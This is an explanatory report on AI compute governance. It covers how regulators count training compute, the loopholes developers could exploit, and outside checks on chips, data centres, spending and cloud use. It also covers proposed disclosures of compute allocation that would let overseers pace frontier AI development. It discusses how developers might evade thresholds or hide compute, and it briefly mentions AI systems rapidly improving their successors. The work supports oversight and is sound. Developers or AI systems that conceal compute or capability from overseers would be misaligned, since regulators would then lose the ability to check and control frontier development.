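The 2023 federal order was so brief on the subject that specialists disagree about which compute it counted. Writers from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and from Google DeepMind took it to cover both pre-training and post-training. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

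Some of these choices change the total more than any plausible error in utilisation would. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because the combined model mostly draws on abilities that its parts already had. The Commission wants developers to include the compute used to produce all the weights they combine, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

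### Seven principles for the accounts

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, drew up rules that would make such totals harder to manipulate:

1. Count everything the developer spends on developing the model, in money and in compute. This includes preparing data, training teachers and building versions that the developer later abandons.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others. They are often impossible to trace, and anyone else could use them too. A developer's own recent releases might still count, or it could publish a half-finished model and then continue from there at no apparent cost.
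3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the data, so that developers have no reason to do less of it.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for instance when the developer has paid to use another company's model.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can examine, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
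6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and let either one trigger the duty. Text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while synthetic text is the other way round.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The first principle is the most demanding. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. Casper and colleagues also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, for proposing that developers count only the training run and leave out abandoned branches. The Commission's exemptions are closer to the Forum's position than to theirs.

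To see the difference in the invented model, suppose the developer built the larger model as a teacher and trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Activity | FLOP | European Commission | California, read narrowly | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.8 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 3.0 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Counted, unless only for safety |
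| Writing private synthetic data | 2.5 × 10^25 | Counted | Left out | Counted |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| **Total** | | **1.03 × 10^26** | **7.8 × 10^25** | **2.2 × 10^26** |

The highest total is almost three times the lowest, and all three describe the same model.

Counting everything is difficult, partly because developers do a lot of research that benefits several models, and there is no obviously correct way to divide it among them. Casper and colleagues admit that some ambiguity will remain and rely on the itemised report to expose it. Erben and colleagues argue for leaving out teacher models because nobody can say how much of a teacher's training ends up as better data for the student. They also disagree with the third principle, arguing that safety training can make a model more capable, so exempting it would weaken the definition.

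The fifth principle seems the most useful of the seven, because a developer that submits only a single number makes all the choices about what to count. If the developer must instead report the FLOP for each activity separately, a regulator can calculate any of the totals in the table, and can still compare this year's models with last year's after the definition has changed.

### Gaps in the legal definitions

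In a paper that predates the Commission's guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos describe four lawful ways a developer could get a stronger model without crossing a threshold. The developer can fine-tune an existing model so heavily that this amounts to training a new one. It can reuse a model it already has, for example as a teacher. It can enlarge an existing model and continue training it. Or it can use less compute for training and let the finished model use more for each answer.

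The Commission has since dealt with some of this by counting fine-tuning and the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds on, which should cover enlarged models. But it expressly excludes the compute used to train teacher models, and it has no rule for compute used to generate answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that none attached a duty to inference.

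There is a further gap when one company modifies another's model. The company making the changes may become legally responsible for the result as its provider. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the main sign of this is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the invented model, a third is about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore add 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the amount that brings a new model under the Act's strictest rules, and still stay below one third.

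Pistillo and Villalobos propose a correction for each gap. A model that learned from a teacher above the threshold could be subject to the same duties as the teacher, regardless of its own training compute. Alternatively, regulators could take into account the compute the developer saved, which they estimate at up to about tenfold for reused models and 20 to 76% for enlarged ones.

The paper suggests counting fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from published data on how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as training compute grows. The loss in those data varied by about 1% by chance, so only an improvement of about 2% was clearly real. Loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%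 that the paper rounds up to 15%. The calculation assumes that an extra FLOP of fine-tuning improves a model about as much as an extra FLOP of pre-training, which is no longer true for one important kind of fine-tuning.

### Where compute and capability part ways

Even a correct total can be a poor guide to what a model can do. When European legislators were drafting the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a better model. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gave three reasons why the connection between training compute and capability was weakening.

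One problem with counting training compute is that some training produces far more capability per FLOP than the rest. The paper's main example is a pair of OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and 50% on the hardest level of MATH, which contains competition problems. At its "high" setting, o1 scored 77% and 95%. The difference came from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. According to the paper, this training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and the same amount of additional pre-training would probably have made almost no difference.

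The comparison relies on best guesses, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o or said how much compute it took. Some of o1's improvement also came from using more compute for each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

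If the guesses about o1 are roughly right, they undermine the case for exempting small amounts of compute. A regulator that ignored fine-tuning below 15% would have ignored the training that turned GPT-4o into o1. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. That could also leave out this kind of training, although the regulator could still ask about any particular technique. An itemised report with no minimum would avoid the problem with little extra work, since a developer knows when it has run a large reinforcement learning job.

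Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind expected the mismatch to grow. Compute for reasoning training was then increasing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast cannot last, because reasoning training would soon use up the whole compute budget. As its share of the budget grows large, it also pushes more models over the threshold, which partly corrects the problem. Total training compute could then become a better or worse guide to capability, depending on whether reasoning training still produces as much capability per FLOP at large scale. The researchers leave that question open.

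Their second reason is that developers also spend compute outside pre-training and post-training, the two stages usually counted. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though the writers call this an extreme case. When an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its researchers partly credited their reward models. A broader definition would count more of this compute, but a regulator would still not know how much each part contributed, which the writers say nobody understands well.

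The third reason is that people use models with tools such as web search, and inside programs that let the models write and run code. The same model can do much more in this setting, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

Ranking a single company's models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

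Better algorithms also weaken the connection between compute and capability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. It is hard to establish how fast this happens. Pistillo and Villalobos's figures for the compute saved by single techniques range from 20% to about 90%, and Erben and colleagues write that measuring such gains at the largest scale is prohibitively expensive. In 2025, Erben and colleagues believed that efficiency was improving more slowly than training compute was growing, but they called this highly uncertain. The uncertainty matters a great deal when setting a threshold meant to last several years. A capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years if efficiency doubled every year, or 1.1 × 10^25 if it tripled.

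### Capability gained after training

Research from 2026 has concentrated on what happens to a model after training. In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a finished model can become more capable. Several of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which gives them an unusually good view of the problem and also an interest in how regulators respond to it.

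"Inference gain" comes from using more compute on each answer. With one such method, Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

"Systems gain" is the improvement that comes from the software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Such software costs much less than pre-training, and anyone can copy the design once it is known.

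"Asset gain" comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as a government's classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. They acknowledge that anyone without access to secret assets would find it very hard to estimate their effect.

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of a model that was more capable than its training compute suggested. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi points out that its developer trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and that it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. He attributes this to R1's long reasoning before it answers. He proposes that developers declare the largest amount of reasoning a user can request for one answer, which they could report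 as easily as any other setting. But one task may involve hundreds of calls to a model, and the compute used for all such tasks can exceed the compute used for training, so a limit on each call is a poor guide to the total.

Some of these findings count more than others against using training compute as a threshold. Extra reasoning and better tools help large models too, and Goemans and colleagues expect complex systems to gain more from a better base model. If all models improve by a similar amount, their order stays the same and a regulator can lower the threshold. The threshold becomes unreliable when a model well below it catches up with models above it, as R1 did.

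### Finding developers to examine

The writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind who listed these faults still accept the usual defence of compute thresholds, which is that the thresholds only have to identify models worth examining. They expect the most capable models to keep coming from those who spend the most. Erben and colleagues would use the count to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP to avoid covering many more. *Beyond Training* also accepts the thresholds as a first filter, but not as a way to govern a model after training.

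This is a good defence when the count misranks models from a developer already on the list. If GPT-5 did use less compute than GPT-4.5, a regulator that judged by FLOP alone would have worried more about the wrong model, but it would have been talking to OpenAI anyway and could have asked about both. R1 is a more serious problem, because its FLOP count would have given a regulator relying on the European threshold no reason to contact DeepSeek about it.

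The defence would fail altogether if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved the ones they had through post-training that uses little compute. Erben and colleagues say that this would defeat compute-based regulation, because no threshold could then separate the most advanced models from many ordinary ones. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025. Goemans and colleagues, writing a year later, expected oversight of models to remain important but thought it would achieve less as more progress came from elsewhere.

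Under European law, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also suggest comparing each model's test results with its reported compute and investigating any model that performs unusually well for the amount reported. R1 would have stood out immediately. The comparison might also catch a developer that had understated its total, but the regulator would have to ask the developer to find out whether the report was false or the training method was clever. It also requires someone outside the company to have tested the model, which usually happens only after release.

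## Checking chips, data centres and spending from outside

Anyone can get some of the outside records of a developer's chips, buildings and payments, and a regulator with the power to demand documents can get most of the rest.

| Record | What it shows | When it arrives | Main source of error | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' published accounts | Total sales in money | Some weeks after each quarter | Price per chip | Anyone |
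| Sales ledgers of chip and server makers | Chips shipped to each buyer | At shipment | Resale, chips in storage | A regulator that can demand them |
| Export licences and customs declarations | Chips crossing a border, declared user | Before or at shipment | Smuggling, false declarations | Mostly governments |
| Cloud contracts and bills | Who rents chips, and how many | Usually monthly | Subletting, affiliated companies | The provider, or a regulator |
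| Satellite images and building permits | Size, cooling, stage of construction | Often months before opening | Misread equipment, changed plans | Anyone, sometimes for a fee |
| Grid connections and meters | Maximum and actual power | Connection before opening, readings afterwards | Power generated on site | The utility, or a regulator |
| Developers' accounts | Money spent and promised | Months later | Scope, prices, leases | Anyone, if the company is listed |

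### Sales and shipments

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how to estimate that number from revenue. It splits Nvidia's revenue from computing products among chip types, based on what executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. The weak point is the price, which Epoch assumes is $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for the GB200, a recent product. At those prices, a billion dollars of sales could mean 24,000 to 30,000 chips.

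Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a rare chance to check the method when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The larger error, 15%, is respectable for a method that relies heavily on press reports of prices. But the Hopper figure is not a fully independent test. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers fixed a bug, found that their count now exceeded Nvidia's, and raised their price assumptions slightly to compensate.

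Huang had in fact spoken of 6 million Blackwell chips, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. If a reporting form asks for "chips" without defining them, a developer could honestly report twice the number the regulator expects.

Chips that a company designs for itself are harder to count. When the company uses them itself, there is no final sale to record, though its contractors still have invoices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips. Google does not disclose how many of its own chips, called TPUs, it has made, so the researchers start from the revenue of Broadcom, which manages their production.

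It is also hard to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it often sells through server makers and distributors, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership points out. Figures for individual buyers can be far apart. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta acquired 224,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, but Meta had announced that January that it planned to buy 340,000, and never confirmed whether it did. A regulator could probably settle the question, but it would need the server makers' ledgers as well as Nvidia's, which may list only the company that built the servers.

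Sellers must apply for an export licence before shipping and name the intended user, so licences are available earlier than other sales records. Customs declarations come later, at the border. Neither covers chips that never cross a border, and smugglers avoid or falsify both. Epoch AI estimates China's chip purchases largely from Nvidia's revenue on chips designed for that market and does not explicitly model smuggled chips.

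### What the buildings show

A modern AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse in satellite images by looking for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they knew in Indiana.

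They then estimate the computers' power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. The number and size of the fans on a cooling unit indicate how much heat it can remove. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), within 1% of the figure implied by a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

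Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW would probably use between 71 and 140 MW at full capacity. This margin is wider than the 20% in the earlier example of a company with 500,000 chips, so such a company could leave out more chips without anyone noticing.

Permits can narrow the margin of error. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre's owner normally needs a permit that states their number and capacity. Permits also describe planned buildings, though the plans can change and some local governments publish very little.

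Permit records don't help if a company installs equipment without applying for a permit. In April 2026, civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that it was running gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi. Cleanview, a commercial data firm, reports that the groups believed there were 33 turbines when they sued. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The counts come from different dates, so some of the turbines may have arrived in between.

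Images are better for checking a site a company has declared than for showing that the company has no others. Epoch AI estimated that as of early December 2026 its database covered 46% (range 30 to 79%) of the world's AI computing capacity. Sites below 100 MW are hard to find, and a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside.

A utility has better information on a data centre's power than satellite images provide, because it must plan the connection before the site opens and reads the meter afterwards. The meter shows actual use, which Epoch AI puts at 60 to 80% of capacity on average. But the public rarely sees the readings, and a company that runs its own gas turbines may draw little from the grid. In that case, a regulator could ask the gas supplier for its records.

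### From megawatts to chips

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test of estimating chips from power because its owner, SpaceXAI (renamed from xAI after SpaceX bought it in February 2026), has published chip numbers. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 946 MW of IT power, which is the power its computing equipment needs, excluding cooling.

To estimate the number of chips, an analyst needs to know how much power each one uses. Colossus 1, the company's older site in the same city, had 200,000 chips and 278 MW of power in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. That is about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Rounding the power up to 300 MW gives 1.5 kW per chip, and at that rate Colossus 2 would have about 630,000 chips. At 2 kW per chip, it would have about 470,000.

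The second estimate is much closer, because Colossus 2 uses newer chips that need more power. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in May before selling shares to the public, describes three batches, which Epoch AI quotes:

- about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW;
- 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW;
- at least 220,000 more GB300 processors with over 400 MW, as the next phase of expansion.

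This adds up to 440,000 chips and 830 MW. Epoch AI takes the 830 MW to be the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for network switches and other equipment, for a total of 946 MW, or 2.15 kW per chip. The chip count estimated at 2 kW per chip was therefore about 7% too high, and the one at 1.5 kW was 43% too high.

The 946 MW and 440,000-chip figures both come from the prospectus, so they don't prove that satellite estimates are accurate. The satellite images helped confirm that the third batch, still a plan in May, had the necessary equipment by mid-June. Independently of the prospectus, the cooling units suggested about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW, both within about 10% of the company's figure.

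Without the prospectus, an analyst who estimated 946 MW and allowed for the usual error, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, would have had a range of 676 to 1,324 MW. At 2.15 kW per chip, that is about 310,000 to 620,000 chips. One in five such estimates would be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Another common mistake is to use the wrong power figure. Epoch AI calculates that a server uses 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips inside it, all the computing equipment 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole site up to 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. The whole site can therefore use up to 2.44 times as much power as the chips alone. On these ratios, the 2.15 kW per chip at Colossus 2 includes about 1.2 kW for the chip itself, while the site needs about 3 kW for each chip. Dividing the power of the whole site by the power of a bare chip would give almost 1.1 million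 chips instead of 440,000. A law that requires companies to report their power should therefore specify which of these figures they must report.

Power is also a poor guide to computing capacity unless the analyst knows the type of chip. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the chips at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated capacity fell from the equivalent of 97,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 53,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

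Estimates like these also go out of date quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first at 1,246 MW.

### What company accounts show

The capital spending that large technology companies publish is a poor guide to how many AI chips they have. Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example, and none of the largest cloud companies publishes the share that goes to AI.

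Prospectuses have made more spending figures public. SpaceX reported capital spending of $10.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, including $7.72 billion on AI, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially and postponed its listing until 2027, so its figures are not yet public.

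Both sets of figures cover less than a full year. American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but generally not of the interim ones, so the $8.95 billion may not have been audited. It is still much more reliable than a figure from a press release, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

Even so, nobody can work out from Anthropic's spending how many chips it used. At a uniform $2 per chip-hour, $8.95 billion would have kept about a million chips running day and night for six months. At $4, it would have kept half a million running. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and the filing does not give each supplier's share or power in gigawatts. These chips differ in speed as well as price.

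Leasing makes it harder to compare companies' spending. A developer that buys its chips pays most of the price upfront but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. One that rents the same chips usually records the rent as it uses them. The two could do the same amount of computing in a year and report very different spending, depending on whether the regulator asked for cash paid or costs recorded.

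Commitments are even less reliable. Tom's Hardware added up Anthropic's contracts for future computing capacity and got roughly $800 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives about the same total. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the company's commitments at $441 billion. These sources evidently counted different things in the same prospectus.

Some of this money may never be paid. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. But The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026) explains that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is less than $4 billion. Outsiders also can't work out the price per chip-hour from the monthly payment alone. Dividing it by the roughly 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 gives almost $8, but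 the payment also covers capacity at Colossus 2, so the real rate is lower by an unknown amount.

Dealings between affiliated companies add to the uncertainty. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A supplier with so many interests in its customer might charge a price far from the market rate, and an estimate of computing based on the bill would then be wrong. A regulator could also overstate the industry's spending by adding SpaceX's spending on Colossus 1 to Anthropic's rent for it, since both pay for the same chips.

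Epoch AI estimates a site's cost by multiplying its IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, which gives about $36 billion for Colossus 2. This figure is useful for budgeting, but it can't be used to check the power estimate because it is calculated from that estimate.

Spending is more useful as a threshold. A company that spends $9 billion on computing in half a year belongs on any list of frontier developers, whatever it paid per chip.

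### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report that put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. The figure was accurate for what it covered, but it misled many commentators, who compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on chips and data centres and concluded that DeepSeek had built a leading model for a tiny fraction of the price.

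DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It was an estimate of what the final training run would have cost, not an amount DeepSeek was billed. The technical report stated that the estimate excluded earlier research and experiments. The estimate also left out salaries and the cost of serving the finished model.

The cost of buying the hardware shows how narrow the published figure was. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Epoch AI assumes cost $25,000 to $35,000 each. At those prices, the chips alone would have cost $51 million to $72 million, around ten times the published figure. DeepSeek could use the chips for other models afterwards, so it would be wrong to count their full price as a cost of V3, but it needed access to all of them to train V3.

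Comparing the run's reported cost with American companies' capital spending was meaningless, because the run took about two months, while the spending bought equipment that would last for years and serve many models. The disclosed chip-hours were more informative, because readers could use them to recalculate the cost at any price. A regulator that asks for the cost of a model should also ask for the chip-hours and the assumed price.

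### Who is using the chips

Satellite images can miss a change in who uses a data centre. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, though the chips still belonged to SpaceXAI, a competitor. When Epoch AI examined a satellite image from 15 June, its analysts saw no major changes since February apart from some new solar panels. They knew the data centre had a new user only because Anthropic had announced it.

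Epoch AI's *Overview* of chip ownership cautions that its figures do not track use, because most frontier developers rent their chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. A law that counted only the chips a developer owned would miss much of Anthropic's computing. Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of how much computing each developer uses, but these are also limited because the terms of many rental deals are secret.

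Foreign sites are harder to check. Satellites still cover them, but a regulator cannot demand records from companies outside its jurisdiction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The mistake about the chips at Wuhu is a reason to treat this estimate with some caution.

An overseer who knew the owner, the tenant and the exact number of chips would still not know what the tenant was doing with them.

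### Cloud reporting, registries and location checks

Cloud providers know more about their customers' computing use than any other outsider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider could use its billing records and basic technical data to estimate how much computing a customer's job used, and to distinguish large-scale training from inference, without reading the customer's code or data. The provider could not tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

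The 2023 executive order instructed the government to make American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues would extend these requirements to domestic customers. Their proposal would reveal more than the lapsed American plan for quarterly reports on clusters, because it covers what customers do with the chips as well as who owns them.

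The main objections concern privacy and evasion. Customers want to keep their business confidential, and a developer trying to avoid oversight might disguise a training job or move to a country with weaker rules. Foreign governments and companies might also avoid American providers that report on them. Heim and colleagues accept that the scheme would need international support to work well, and that methods for classifying jobs are not yet robust against deliberate evasion.

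Some providers also belong to the developer they would report on. Google's data centres serve Google's own AI researchers, so a report from its cloud business would not be independent. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover computing that a company provides to itself. This would close a loophole, but the company would still be reporting on itself. To check these companies, a regulator would still need records from chip makers and utilities.

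A chip registry would list every AI chip with its owner and location, starting at the factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. Few companies make the chips, while a secret data centre may be hard to find, and better distributed training will let developers spread one training run over many smaller sites. Inspectors could begin at once by counting the chips in a building and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

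Remote location checks would require less access. Several servers around the world would send signals to a chip and time its replies. If a reply returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, because light cannot make a longer round trip in that time. Several measurements give an approximate location. The chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and the check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on another device. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to need better protection against tampering, and either new chips or an extra processor beside the existing ones.

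Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about agreements between rival states, where the cheat might be a government with an intelligence service. A domestic regulator faces an easier problem. If sellers had to register every large chip sale and owners had to register resales and moves, inspectors could check the registry against a sample of sites. A listed company would risk a great deal by hiding a hundred thousand chips. The cost would rise steeply if the registry also had to prevent secret training across small sites, since Scher and Thiergart think even groups of 5,000 chips might then need monitoring.

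A registry of chip locations also doesn't show who is using each chip, because an owner can rent a chip to someone else without moving it. A regulator would therefore need to combine the registry with reports from cloud providers on which companies are using their chips.

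## Reporting how a company divides its compute

A frontier developer can move its chips from serving customers to training a new model without changing anything an outsider would see. In 2026, several groups therefore proposed that developers report how much of their compute goes to each kind of work. This breakdown is a logged input, but its parts have to add up to the developer's total compute, which outsiders can estimate from chips and power.

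Most of the interest in this reporting comes from people who want to be able to slow, or "pace", AI development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed to do this, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes limits on companies' inputs and methods, such as compute, as the most representative proposal so far. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes waiting until automated AI research passes a danger threshold, then giving companies incentives to move compute and staff from the risky research to other work, such as serving customers and building applications.

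Whoever enforces a limit of this kind has to know how the company uses its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this holds even for rules that don't mention compute. For example, if a rule bars a company from using a new model in its own research for the first few months, an auditor who sees only some of the company's chips can't tell whether the model is running on the others.

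Some disclosure has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes compute allocation as one of three measurements, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor all three.

### What the total leaves out

Somebody who saw only Anthropic's total spending on compute would have underestimated how fast its spending on new models was growing. The total grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated from the company's prospectus that spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion. The share spent on serving paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, although revenue grew 14-fold.

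A report on how a company divides its compute also covers compute used outside training runs. Lifland warns that if a rule only delays large runs, researchers will keep finding better algorithms in small experiments, and the next approved run will use all of them at once. A limit on all research compute would slow the experiments too.

Percentages can mislead when total compute is growing. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 20%. If its compute then grows as fast as Anthropic's spending did, within a year it will be doing more capability research than before the cut, because 20% of a total 3.8 times as large is 77% of the old total. That is still far less than it would have done at 64%. A disclosure should give chip-hours as well as percentages so that readers can tell a reduction from slower growth.

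Progress isn't proportional to compute either. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a company back less than one might expect. Better algorithms can also speed up progress with no change in compute. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this objection in a personal capacity in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI had just proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity would reflect better pre-training algorithms, but Mowshowitz notes that it leaves out post-training and is hard to compare between companies. An overseer can therefore treat the division of compute as evidence of a company's effort, but needs another measure to track its progress.

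### Dean and Larsen's scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out a scheme, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, for producing and checking figures on how a company divides its compute.

The company first logs every job in a database. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company also records the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any agents or further jobs it started. For a job that runs a finished model, it records which model ran, how many tokens it processed, and whether the work was later used in training. It also keeps transcripts, except for customers whose contracts forbid retaining their data.

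The second step is to convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sort the jobs. The conversion can change the result substantially. For example, if a company has 100,000 old chips serving customers and 100,000 new ones doing research, research takes 50% of the compute when every chip counts equally, 67% when a new chip counts as two old ones, and 75% when it counts as three. Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish its conversion ratios, which would at least let readers redo the calculation.

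Staff and AI systems sort jobs into categories. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Capability work includes training, experiments on algorithms, preparing data, and the company's own use of models for any of these. Chips that are switched off, kept as spares or not yet in service count as idle.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company. A blog version of the proposal, which Larsen and Dean (2026) posted the next day, also shows the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research:

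| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the data later helps training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability work takes 66% of the compute before the change and 20% after it, counting the customer data that helps training. The 1% in the table is the 20% total minus the 19% for research. The blog version estimates that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. It says a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster and that governments should use the time to agree on something more durable.

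The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. The company would explain its methods, list the discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as non-capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time, falling to about 45% if the share was a fiftieth. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capability work from the company's description.

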